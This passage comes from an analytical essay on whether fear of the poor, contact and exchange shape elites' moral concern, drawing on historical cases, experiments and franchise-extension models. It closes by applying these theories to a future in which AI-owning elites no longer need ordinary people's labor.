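The experiment is only modest evidence that seeing poverty makes people less generous. With the results for white and Black actors combined, the fall was 4.4 percentage points, which was not significant at the 5 percent level, and Sands had predicted the opposite result. The experiment covered 2,591 requests for a signature, but each half hour with an actor in place counts as one observation, so there were only 74 observations.

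Sands suggests that a poor man may remind well-off people that they are well off and might pay the tax. White passersby may also blame a poor white man for his poverty because they believe people like themselves succeed through effort. Either explanation could account for the different results for white and Black actors.

### Why exposure and contact could differ

A Delhi pupil who does schoolwork with a poor classmate learns whether the classmate is funny or good at sums, while a Boston shopper who sees a poor man learns only that he is badly dressed and has to fill in the rest from what she already believes about the poor. Allport expected casual contact to increase prejudice for similar reasons, warning that "the more contact the more trouble". Paluck, Green and Green cite a 2014 experiment by Ryan Enos in which Spanish speakers waited at commuter train stations without talking to the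 other passengers, and prejudice among non-Hispanic passengers increased.

Sands also expects repeated meetings with poor people to have a different effect, possibly the opposite one. Her participants didn't stop to talk to the man or spend a day at a homeless shelter, she says in *Exposure to inequality reduces support for 'millionaire's tax'* (2017).

But the two studies also differ in their participants and in what they measured. Rao observed how pupils in India shared small sums and chose teammates, while Sands measured support for a permanent tax among mostly white adult passersby in the United States. Someone might become kinder to poor people she meets and still oppose the tax. For a better test, researchers would randomly assign rich adults either to see poor people or to work alongside them, then ask everyone about the same policy.

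### When work is no longer shared

Rich and poor adults who live in different neighborhoods and went to different schools may still meet at work. How much this improves their relations probably depends on the kind of work. Lowe describes an experiment in which Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers in an Indian factory to all-Hindu teams or teams that included Muslims. Working with Muslims improved Hindus' attitudes only on tasks that required constant coordination, such as assembly lines. These were also the tasks on which mixed teams produced less. An employer interested only in output would therefore separate Hindus and Muslims on the tasks where working together improves attitudes.

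Few jobs bring rich and poor people together as equals. An executive may pass the office cleaner every evening without needing to coordinate with her, and if they do talk, he is the one who can complain to her boss. Greene and colleagues ran an experiment in Mexico in which supporters of opposing parties worked in pairs for ten minutes. In some pairs both partners' answers counted equally, and in others only one partner's answers counted. People in both kinds of pairs became more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only among equals. The groups were political parties rather than classes, so this is indirect evidence that contact between executives and cleaners does little to build lasting tolerance.

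If machines did the work of cleaners, drivers and assistants, the rich would lose contact that is often brief and unequal. They would also lose closer contact, such as that between a surgeon and the nurse she relies on. The remaining meetings might be more like those on Boston's streets, unless schools, sports clubs or neighborhoods brought people together.

The Delhi case shows that a government can require this, but the government had that power because the schools stood on state land. The few schools that were exempt, typically because their land belonged to a charitable trust or the federal government, continued to admit only rich children. A rich minority that needed nothing from the state would be harder to push into sharing its schools.

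### What distance removes

Distance prevents some hostility. People who never meet can't compete for the same seats or insult each other, and a rich person who never sees a beggar has no occasion to blame him. If Sands is right, hiding poverty from the rich might make them slightly more willing to pay to relieve it.

But distance also prevents the friendships that changed the Delhi pupils. Distance, like safety, might return a rich person's γ to about zero after unpleasant encounters had lowered it, but people with no income need γ to be higher than that.

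Keeping to one's own group might also strengthen favoritism. In a Nigerian experiment by Scacco and Warren, which Lowe discusses, young men who took a computer course only with members of their own religion later favored their own group more than men who took no course did. They gave more money to both religious groups, but the increase was larger for their own. But across five experiments of this type, the average effect on relations with outsiders was close to zero.

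Separation also affects the poor. An online experiment with 1,440 Americans, reported in Nautilus, suggests that people with lower incomes favor more redistribution when they see many richer people around them, but that the risk of conflict also rises. A rich minority that lived out of sight might therefore face less anger and weaker demands for redistribution.

Friendly contact could weaken those demands too. *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* covers 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. Those with more contact with advantaged groups perceived less injustice and were less likely to take collective action, though the correlations were only about −0.07 and something other than contact could explain them. Still, if Li is right that poor people's survival depends on whether anyone organizes to demand it, friendly contact could leave them worse off by making them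 less willing to organize without making the rich more willing to pay.

People can change how they see a group without getting to know its members. In door-to-door experiments by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, a short conversation in which residents considered a transgender person's point of view increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and by about half as much in later studies. According to Lowe's reanalysis, the conversation mattered much more than whether the canvasser was transgender. Somebody else could therefore speak for the poor to rich people who never meet them, as long as the rich were still willing to talk.

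## When the rich fear the poor

People can fear a group they never meet. In nineteenth-century France, many wealthy people thought the workers crowding into the cities were criminals who spread disease and might revolt at any moment. The threat theory predicts that people exclude those they fear. The rich often excluded the poor, but some frightened elites also paid for public health and schools, or gave more people the vote.

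### The "dangerous classes"

In late 1831, silk weavers in Lyon revolted. Soon afterward, the journalist Saint-Marc Girardin wrote in the *Journal des Débats*, a Paris newspaper, that the barbarians threatening society now lived in the suburbs of France's manufacturing cities, not in the Caucasus or the steppes. *The Making of the Citizen-Worker* (Tomasello, 2024) describes how other writers likened the poor to Native Americans and colonized Africans, as if people who had moved from the French countryside belonged to a different race.

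Cholera reached Paris the following March and killed 18,402 people there in four months. It broke out in the poorest districts, and many commentators saw the epidemic and the Lyon revolt as symptoms of the same illness. Rag-sellers rioted against the public health measures, and a larger uprising began in June at the funeral of General Lamarque, who had died of cholera.

The phrase "dangerous classes" owes much of its fame to Frégier's 1840 book about crime and vice among the urban poor. Its title means "On the dangerous classes of the population in large cities, and the means of making them better". In 1958 the historian Louis Chevalier took up the idea in a history of Paris between 1800 and 1850. He argued that Parisians of the time understood the conflict between rich and poor as a struggle between physically different races. Chevalier used novels as well as crime statistics, and novels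 are better evidence of what their readers feared than of how the poor behaved.

Fear also didn't depend only on danger. The historian Catherine Kudlick compared the 1832 epidemic with a similar one in 1849. The first caused a frenzy in the press and popular literature, while the second met with relative silence, even though a revolution had overthrown the king the year before.

### Presenting the poor as an emergency

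In their 1998 book *Security*, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe a way of spreading fear that they call securitization. A speaker presents a group or problem as a danger to the survival of something the audience values. If the audience agrees, the speaker can take measures that people would normally reject, such as suspending elections. Securitization can succeed even when the danger isn't real, which fits Buchanan and Powell's claim that leaders can exploit false beliefs about threats.

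In Brazil in the early 1960s, poor people in the countryside were demanding land. According to *Poverty in the Eyes of Brazilian Elites* (Reis, 2010), the upper classes' fear of these demands was crucial in justifying the military coup that put the army in power for over 20 years.

By the 1990s, land reform was the most popular remedy for inequality in her survey of Brazilian leaders, though few business leaders chose it. Interviews suggested it was popular because many leaders imagined it would send the poor of the big cities back to the countryside, where they could feed themselves out of sight. Elites no longer treated land reform as an emergency, but they still wanted to get away from the poor.

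### When fear leads to help

French doctors disagreed about how cholera spread. Some thought people caught it from each other and wanted to isolate the sick. Others blamed foul air and wanted to clean up the districts where the poor lived. The same fear could therefore support either isolating people or improving their living conditions, depending on how people thought the disease spread.

Rich Parisians could also leave, as Alexis de Tocqueville's mother did after five people died on the corner of her street. But those who stayed were not safe, and even the head of government died. An official commission later found that death rates in the overcrowded poor districts were twice the average.

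Tomasello argues that investigations like this one helped turn fear of the poor into a project of social reform. The poor, once called "barbarians," gradually came to be seen as honest workers, and Girardin himself wrote in 1859 that the challenge was how to admit them to society. But they gained respect largely as workers, so people without work could not gain it in the same way.

The sociologist Abram de Swaan studied how public schooling, health care and welfare developed in western Europe and the United States. De Swaan, Manor and colleagues (2000), in *Elite Perceptions of the Poor*, list three beliefs that make elites more willing to provide for the poor:

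- What happens to the poor affects the elites too. The poor may threaten them through crime, disease or revolt, or be useful to them as workers, soldiers, customers or voters.
- Elites bear some responsibility for the condition of the poor.
- Workable remedies exist, or somebody could create them.

Even elites who hold all three beliefs may fail to act, because each member would rather the others paid. Suppose a sewer system costs $10 million and would save each of 1,000 rich families $20,000 in illness and lost business. Together the families would come out $10 million ahead. But no family would build it alone, and each would do best if the other 999 paid. De Swaan thinks this is why elites eventually accepted taxes that forced all of them to contribute.

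A family with no concern for the poor would still vote for that sewer. Its γ, the weight on an outsider's payoff in Böhm and colleagues' formula, could be zero. The history of welfare therefore doesn't refute the threat theory as an account of moral concern, but it shows that fear alone doesn't reliably predict how the rich will treat the poor.

### What elites told interviewers

Reis tested de Swaan's conditions in a survey of 320 Brazilian politicians, senior officials, business leaders and union leaders. Fifty-two percent named violence, crime or insecurity as the worst consequence of poverty in large cities, while only 8 percent named social conflict or chaos. Most also believed in remedies, and 86 percent said free basic education for everyone was both desirable and achievable.

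They did not feel responsible for providing it. Only 10 percent chose a more progressive income tax as the best way to reduce inequality, and 3 percent chose a wealth tax. Reis then interviewed 80 members of the elite at length. When she asked whether they would pay more tax for better schools, a typical reply was "Of course not, we already pay too many taxes." They said the state should act, and even senior officials spoke of the state as if they had no part in it. Most had helped a poor person they knew, but they rarely felt the same duty to strangers.

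Whether the rich act together may depend on what they fear. A rich family can protect itself from burglars with a wall and a guard, even if its neighbors don't, but it can't protect itself from a revolution so easily. Reis found that Brazilian and South African elites feared crime but not revolt, so they had less reason than nineteenth-century Europeans to act together.

*Elite Perceptions of Poverty* (Hossain and Moore, 1999) found that Bangladeshi elites felt unthreatened by the poor and generally considered them deserving. The elites showed little of the fear that can lead to repression, but also little urgency about poverty.

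*Elite Perceptions of Poverty and Inequality* (Reis and Moore, 2005) collects research on these three countries as well as Haiti and the Philippines. A review in the *International Social Security Review* concludes that most elites in developing countries doubt that public action can solve poverty. Brazilian elites were unusual in believing that it could, but they were unwilling to pay for it.

These studies recorded what people said, and none followed the same elites as their fears changed. They show that some of de Swaan's three conditions can hold without the others, but they don't show that meeting all three would produce a welfare state.

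### Why promises may not prevent a revolt

Fear of revolution may also explain why elites gave up some political power. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why the rich would give the vote to people who would use it to tax them, when the rich could have kept power and paid the poor to stay calm.

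Their answer is that the poor would not have believed the payments would last. Poor people can organize a revolt only occasionally, and once the danger has passed, the rich have no reason to keep paying. The vote is much harder to take back. Like the institutions Sauer recommends, it can protect people regardless of how the rich feel about them.

Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that 90 poor people earn $10,000 a year each and 10 rich people earn $110,000 each. If the poor could vote, they would tax all incomes at 40 percent and divide the money equally among everyone. Each poor person would pay $4,000 and receive $8,000, ending up with $14,000. A revolution would destroy almost half of the economy but give the poor the rest, or $12,000 each. The poor would therefore rather revolt than accept $10,000, but they would prefer the vote to a revolution.

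Now suppose the rich keep power and pay the same $4,000 only in years when a revolt is possible. To a poor person, this arrangement is worth the equivalent of a steady yearly income of

y + T × [1 − β(1 − q)]

where y is her ordinary income, T is the payment, q is the chance that a revolt is possible in any later year, and β is how much she values next year's income compared with this year's. If β is 0.9 and a revolt is possible one year in four, the arrangement is worth $11,300 a year. That is less than the $12,000 from a revolution, so the rich have to share power. If a revolt is possible three years in five, it is worth $12,560, and payments are enough.

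So the poor may be less likely to win the vote when they are better organized, because the rich have to keep paying them even if they can't vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, kept elite rule and introduced a welfare state, while Britain and France extended the vote. Germany fits the theory well, but it is only one country.

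### When force is cheaper

The rich might also use force. The main model in the 2000 paper doesn't include this option, but Acemoglu and Robinson's later work does. In the example, a rich person would keep $74,000 if the poor had the vote ($110,000 minus $44,000 in tax, plus the $8,000 that everyone receives). Sharing power therefore costs each rich person $36,000 a year, and repression is the better choice for them if it costs less than that:

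| Yearly cost of repression per rich person | Income with repression | Income with shared power | What the rich choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $60,000 | $74,000 | Share power |
| $40,000 | $70,000 | $74,000 | Share power |
| $30,000 | $80,000 | $74,000 | Repress |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $74,000 | Repress |

The poor are equally angry and well organized in every row. Only the cost of repression changes. That cost includes soldiers' pay, damaged property and work lost to strikes and imprisonment. The risk of failure also matters. If repression cost $30,000 but had a one in four chance of failing and leaving the rich with nothing, they would end up with only $60,000 on average and would do better to share power.

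The table assumes that the rich care only about their own money. If repression costs a rich person $30,000, she gains $6,000 by choosing it over sharing power, while 90 poor people lose $4,000 each, or $360,000 in all. If she had the deciding vote and ignored the effects on other rich people, she would share power as long as she valued a poor person's dollar at more than about 1.7 cents of her own money. So a very small amount of moral concern could change the outcome when repression is only slightly cheaper than sharing power. If repression cost her $10,000, she would have to value a poor person's dollar at more than 7 cents.

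### Machine breakers and the Reform Act

In 1831 the British prime minister, Earl Grey, said his plan to extend the vote was meant to prevent a revolution. Politicians may exaggerate such dangers to win support, so in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) looked for evidence in how people voted.

They used the Swing riots, in which English farm laborers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines between August 1830 and the spring of 1831. The laborers were already suffering from a poor harvest and worsening conditions, and the machines were doing work they had been paid for. Landowners and farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", a mythical figure.

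The general election of 1831 was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. At most 3 percent of the population could vote. Aidt and Franck compared 244 constituencies and found that each additional riot within 10 kilometers raised the Whigs' share of the seats by 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which would account for about 4.5 points of the Whigs' 13.7-point gain since the previous year.

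Two results suggest that places with more riots were not already turning toward the Whigs. The number of riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, held before the riots peaked, and riots more than 50 kilometers away made no clear difference in 1831. The riots spread along the roads from Kent, so Aidt and Franck also tried to isolate their effect by using walking distance from the village where the riots started. This raised the estimate to 2.53 points per riot. At that rate, the riots would have added 24 points on average, far more than the Whigs gained, so the smaller estimate is easier to believe.

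Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck 2019) examines the vote of March 1831, when the House of Commons passed an early version of the bill by a majority of one. It finds that violent unrest in towns had some influence on members, but rural unrest had none. It also finds that peaceful campaigning played an important role, and that some members supported reform because their counties stood to gain seats.

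A more serious difficulty is that the laborers didn't get the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 enfranchised mainly better-off householders and tenants, and the electorate grew only from 2–3 percent of the population to 4–6 percent. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, extending the vote can't guarantee the poor anything if they remain a minority of voters. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor. If so, fear led the elite to give the vote to people who might have led a revolution rather than to the rioters.

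The government also sent troops to put down the riots, so it combined repression and reform, which the table treats as alternatives. The Whigs used force against the laborers while offering the vote to people with property. They had wanted to include these people since long before the riots and expected their support.

Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform outside Britain, in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class contributed too, especially to votes for women.

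### Fear of unrest in the AI industry

Some people who build AI now worry about a similar danger. *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass*, an April 2026 *New York Times* essay by Jasmine Sun, describes the fear that AI will leave ordinary people without economic power. A researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies told Sun that some colleagues worry about jobs and inequality because they care about people, while others expect "instability, insurrection and revolution", which is "bad for business".

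The first group has a positive γ, while the second could have a γ of zero and still want to prevent mass poverty. One anonymous remark can't show how many people belong to each group. But *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (Sun, 2026) draws on more than 50 interviews, and industry sources tended to be more worried about jobs in private than on the record.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly in 2025 that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value. He seemed worried about what would happen to them, not about what they might do. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told Sun that industrialization had upset the relationship between capital and labor and helped bring about fascism and communism.

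OpenAI also published a list of remedies in April 2026, including higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, a 32-hour workweek and a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. When Sun asked which bills it supported, the company declined to name any. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the creation of an underclass "a societal choice" but would not say whether his company would lobby for redistribution. Like the Brazilian elites, these leaders see a danger and can name remedies, but expect the government to act.

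They also disagree about whom to support. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that spent more than $2 million on advertisements against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who wants to tax AI and pay the money directly to Americans. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs him. Bores had also introduced safety regulation for large AI developers, so neither side was necessarily responding to his tax plan.

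## Whether the conditions would hold between AI-empowered elites and people whose work is not needed

A permanent underclass is still a fear about the future. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites early evidence that unemployment has risen by 16 percent in junior jobs exposed to AI, but not among experienced workers, and says it is still unclear whether AI will cause mass unemployment. So AI may already be making it harder to start some careers, but it hasn't left most people without jobs.

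An AI-empowered elite would be a small group that controls AI systems able to do most work, including governing and policing. No such group exists yet, so predictions about how it would treat everyone else have to come from theories about other circumstances.

### Work that might remain

The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why people might still have work even if machines could do every task better. One is comparative advantage. Leaving a person idle wastes her time, so it makes sense for machines to do the tasks where their lead is greatest and for her to do something else. But her pay might be tiny. If a machine cooks 20 meals an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, each meal costs 5 cents, so a human cook who makes two meals an hour can't charge more than 10 cents an hour.

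People also value some things because a human does them. Chess is very popular although computers have long played it better than any human, and a dying patient may want comfort from someone who can feel for him. Finally, many people believe that only a human should sentence a prisoner or decide to fire a weapon. Susskind thinks all these reasons could weaken as machines improve.

Jobs of this kind would keep some complementarity between rich and poor, but a few thousand rich people can employ only so many musicians and nurses. Jobs that exist for moral reasons might protect more people. If a human officer had to approve every use of force, she could refuse to let a crowd be shot, even if nobody needed the crowd's labor.

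### When the state stops needing its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people keep governments and economies working in their favor partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because states need their labor, taxes and military service. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and they may refuse orders or let someone else overthrow him.

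Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people may matter more than elections, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. AI could gradually remove that need without anyone planning to seize power. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that didn't.

Taxes show how large the change could be. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of the whole economy:

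L / (1 + εL)

Here L is labor's share of national income, and ε reflects how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. Labor's share has been roughly 60 percent in the United States for a century. If it fell to 10 percent, with ε at 0.5, the maximum would fall from 46 percent of the economy to just under 10 percent. The government would then have to rely mainly on taxes from AI companies and their owners.

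Both papers compare such a government to a rentier state, one funded by sources such as oil rather than by its citizens' work. Irwin and colleagues say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes can neglect its people, but not all such governments do.

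Kulveit and colleagues allow for a similar range of outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people live comfortably but lose their influence. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

### How secure would the elite be?

According to the luxury-good hypothesis, inclusive morality needs safety and wealth. The owners of AI would have the wealth, at least at first. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, expect that people with few savings might be unable to support themselves once AI can do their jobs, while a larger share of income goes to owners of capital. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that this shift would also further entrench existing powers.

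However, wealthy people don't necessarily feel safe. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that some people who have grown rich from AI fear a populist revolt. Senator Elizabeth Warren had just called for new taxes on wealth and data centers, citing Silicon Valley's own warnings about a "permanent underclass". Axios also reports a $250 million commitment to help workers and communities through the disruption. The people who fear a revolt are already far richer than almost anyone in history, so getting richer still may not calm them.

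*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* gives elites another reason to worry. It argues that machines would eventually displace billionaires too, no matter what shares or weapons they owned. An elite that believed this might hoard resources for a struggle against the machines or other owners.

Rival states would add to the pressure. Suppose two states have economies of equal size, and each would grow by 50 percent a year if it reinvested everything it produced. One spends a tenth of its output on people who don't work, so it grows by 45 percent. After ten years, its rival's economy is 40 percent larger. If the first state's rulers fear an attack, they may decide that this spending is too dangerous, however rich they are.

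War can also make people kinder to their own side, as in Sierra Leone, but this would help people whose work isn't needed only if rulers regarded them as part of that side. In past wars, rulers had a practical reason to do so because they needed soldiers.

Rivalry within the elite might protect people more. The Whigs backed giving the vote to people they expected to support them in return. But a faction has little reason to win over people who can't bring it votes, soldiers or money, so this protection would last only if people could still offer at least one of these.

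### Fear of revolt

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that gives the masses just enough to keep them from revolting. A selfish elite would therefore give less if revolts became less likely to succeed.

Suppose a successful revolt would leave each poor person with $12,000 a year and a failed one with nothing. If a revolt has an even chance of success, people with no other income will accept any payment above $6,000 a year. If the chance is one in a hundred, they will accept anything above $120.

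AI could bring about this change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a robot police force and army that would obey every order and put down any uprising. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a state stop protests before they began. The elite would then have less reason to fear the poor and so, if the threat theory is right, less reason to hate them, but also less reason to pay them.

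The vote might protect people for longer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) says that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments could direct help to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to write, interpret and carry out the law. The vote would also fail to protect people if the robots guarding parliament obeyed their owner rather than the winner of an election.

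### Something to trade

People who can't sell their labor might still own something others want. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that governments give each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease. Citizens could withhold it, much as workers can go on strike. If exchange sustains moral concern, this would be better than a cash payment, because the rich would have to keep trading with everyone else.

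The keys' leverage would depend on how much computing power they controlled. If citizens held 40 percent of a country's supply, a boycott could cripple its economy, but if they held 1 percent, the owners of the rest might hardly notice. The government would also have to stop owners from building data centers outside the system, and it could cancel the keys. So the proposal restores exchange only as long as an institution protects it.

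### Beliefs about danger

A harmless population could still suffer if the elite thought it was dangerous. Rich people who no longer met poor people at work would know them mainly through news, staff and security systems. Companies that sell protection profit from alarming reports. The elite would lose little by believing these reports and turning away harmless people, so even a small chance of danger would be enough to make distrust seem worthwhile.

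The elite could also influence what everyone else believes. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models leaders who need a majority's approval and can pay to change public opinion. These leaders have an incentive to keep the public divided, and they divide it faster when AI makes persuasion cheaper. Competition between elites can reverse this, because a group that has a majority may prefer to unite the public to keep its rivals out of power.

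A divided public would find it harder to organize a revolt or defend its rights. But the model applies only while leaders need the public's approval. Once they no longer needed it, they would have less reason to spend money on persuading people.

### If generosity becomes cheap

The blogger Scott Alexander is more hopeful. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he tells well-off people in Silicon Valley that they would be fine even if a few oligarchs took control. He jokes that, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, they would at worst each own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

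He gives the serious version in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew 100-fold, 1 percent of its wealth would be enough to keep people as well off as they are now. If it grew a millionfold, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. Amodei has since gone further, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

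A little arithmetic shows why a small amount of concern might be enough. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and a rich person weights that value by γ when the dollar goes to an outsider. She will give to anyone for whom

w < γ × W

where w is that person's income and W is what she has left for herself. The table shows what each person would receive if there were one rich person for every 1,000 people with no income:

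| Weight on outsiders (γ) | Rich person's income is $10 million | Rich person's income is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.00001 | About $100 | About $9,900 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 |

Growth can make up for a very small γ, but not for a γ of zero. If γ is negative, growth also makes cruelty easier for the rich to afford. Alexander's argument therefore works only if the rich care at least a little about everyone else. This is a modest requirement, since even in the least generous of Henrich's societies, players gave an anonymous person about a quarter of the money.

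But the calculation also assumes that necessities stay cheap. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy 100-fold while the economy grows 100-fold, keeping everyone fed and housed takes the same share of output as before. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen while entertainment and other digital goods become almost free.

People also do not always keep their promises. Fortune notes that critics say most signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, have not yet given it away. Anthropic's founders may well be different, but their successors or the owners of other AI companies may not be.

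A more serious problem is that generosity may not give the recipients any power, so they can lose what they receive whenever the giver changes his mind. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a future in which a permanent underclass is rich by today's standards but others own the galaxies. The owners could provide well for the underclass, as people do for pets, without thinking its members have any right to what they are given.

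Alexander accepts some of this. He calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people serious concerns, and says people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before the economy grows enough to help them.

### How long would today's values last?

The people who run AI companies mostly grew up in safe, rich societies. If the level of threat in childhood has a lasting effect on how much people care about others, their concern should survive an attack on a data center. It might not if concern for others changes with the current level of threat.

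Their children would grow up safe too, but might never share a classroom or a workplace with anyone poor. Tolerance in India's old ports lasted for centuries after the trade that had encouraged it ended, though it seems to have weakened. A similar decline in the concern of the rich for the poor need not be a disaster. If γ halved every 30 years while the incomes of the rich rose eightfold over the same period, γ × W would still quadruple, and so would the amount each poor person received. By this reckoning, a slow loss of concern is much less dangerous than a sudden scare that pushes γ to zero or below.

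Laws could help protect people from such a scare. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI while they still have an incentive to. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander also expects cheap AI labor to weaken the pressure on states to serve their citizens, but thinks existing democracies might last for at least a while. That period may be the best time to set up protections that are hard to reverse.

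### Two possible futures

In one future, the owners of AI are secure. Robots guard them, nobody is rioting, and most people live far away on small government payments. In the other, the owners fear both rival states and their own citizens, who are protesting about lost jobs and sometimes sabotaging data centers.

| | Secure elite, quiet population | Insecure elite, restive population | What would help the population most |
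|---|---|---|---|
| Threat view | Little hostility, but possibly little concern | Hostility and exclusion | Making the elite feel safe, and giving it some other reason to care |
| Exchange view | Concern fades because there is nothing to trade | Concern fades, though the elite may pay for peace | Giving people something the elite needs |
| Institutional view | Payments continue unless those in power change the rules | Depends on whether courts and elections still control the police | Making the rules hard to change before a crisis |

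The quiet future, in which everyone is safe, separates the threat and exchange views most clearly. Buchanan and Powell's view implies that the elite would at least be capable of caring about the population, although Buchanan and Powell concede that safety alone is not enough. If concern depends on exchange, it would slowly disappear despite this safety. Evoconservatives would expect it to disappear sooner.

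In the restive future, the protests that turned the elite against the population could also win concessions. The outcome would depend largely on whether the elite stood to lose more from repression or from sharing. If it would lose more from repression, it might extend rights to people it disliked, as frightened elites have done before. If robots made repression easy, rulers would have both a motive to hurt people and the means to do it. So a population might do better to protest while the police are still human, and the quiet future may be safer for it once robots replace them.

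### When usefulness falls to zero

Combining Jedwab and colleagues' model of persecution with Esteban and colleagues' model of mass killing gives a simple rule. An elite attacks if

B + R > U + C

where B is how much it blames the group, R is the value of the resources the group uses, U is the group's usefulness, and C is the cost of violence, including any distress the elite would feel at harming people.

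For people whose labor nobody needs, U is zero. This removes a protection, but it doesn't give the elite a motive to harm them. Suppose C is 5. A group that nobody blames (B = 0), living on land that nobody wants (R = 1), is safe. If the elite discovers that the land is ideal for power plants, R might rise to 7, and the group is in danger. It is also in danger if someone blames it for sabotage and B rises to 6.

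However, an elite doesn't need violence to stop sending money. If the group lives on payments from the elite, those payments are part of R, and the elite would suffer little from ending them beyond any discomfort its members feel. People could therefore starve even if nobody would have attacked them. The elite would have to use force to take farms that people owned, so owning land might protect them better than an income would.

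### Why rulers might fear people they don't need

Peter Frase thinks uselessness would itself make people look dangerous. In his 2011 essay *Four Futures*, he imagines futures in which machines do all the work, but which differ in whether resources are abundant and whether an elite still rules. If resources are abundant but an elite rules, its members charge everyone else to use their patents and copyrights. They still need customers, so they have a reason to give people money, although each would rather the others paid.

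Frase expects a much worse outcome if resources are scarce and an elite rules. The rich would fear for their property because of a large, poor population that nobody needs. They could buy people off, but Frase thinks this would encourage further demands. They could also retreat behind walls, but would always worry that the walls might fail. He concludes that they might eventually decide to kill the poor. In a later book, which Szetela quotes, Frase writes that the poor are "merely a danger and an inconvenience" to rulers who don't depend on workers.

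Frase's argument combines the two ways of losing moral standing, because becoming useless is what makes people a threat. But the argument holds only if the poor are strong enough to frighten the rich and too weak to stop the rich from killing them. Both could be true for a time, perhaps while the rich were still building their robot army. Once the army was ready, the poor would pose so little real danger that killing them would no longer make the rich much safer.

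The rich might still be afraid, because fear doesn't always match the actual danger, as the two French cholera epidemics showed. And if resources really were scarce, the rich would have a motive to take them even if they weren't afraid.

Frase may also be too pessimistic about buying people off. Western Europe's welfare states have lasted for generations without the poor seizing the property of the rich. But those economies were growing and needed workers, so this is better evidence against his claim about rising demands than against his prediction for a world of scarcity. He presents his four futures as simplified possibilities rather than forecasts.

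### Predicting a few rulers

Most of the evidence about threat, trade and moral concern comes from averages over many people. Yet people in the same circumstances can differ widely, as students' moral circles did within each country. These differences tend to cancel out in a large population, but with only a handful of rulers, one person's character could decide what happens to everyone else.

How rulers divide power would then matter a great deal. Suppose one person in ten would be cruel if given complete power, and rulers are chosen at random. A single ruler has a 10 percent chance of being cruel. If five rulers decide everything by majority vote, the chance of a cruel majority is less than 1 percent. But if the five divide the world and each rules a part alone, the chance that at least one part has a cruel ruler is 41 percent. People who gain such power in reality may be unusually ambitious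 or ruthless, which would make all these chances higher.

There is also no close historical precedent for how rulers behave when they need no one else's work. Slave owners needed slaves, and medieval lords needed peasants. Oil monarchies may need little from their own citizens, but they rely on foreign workers, foreign customers and guards who could refuse an order.
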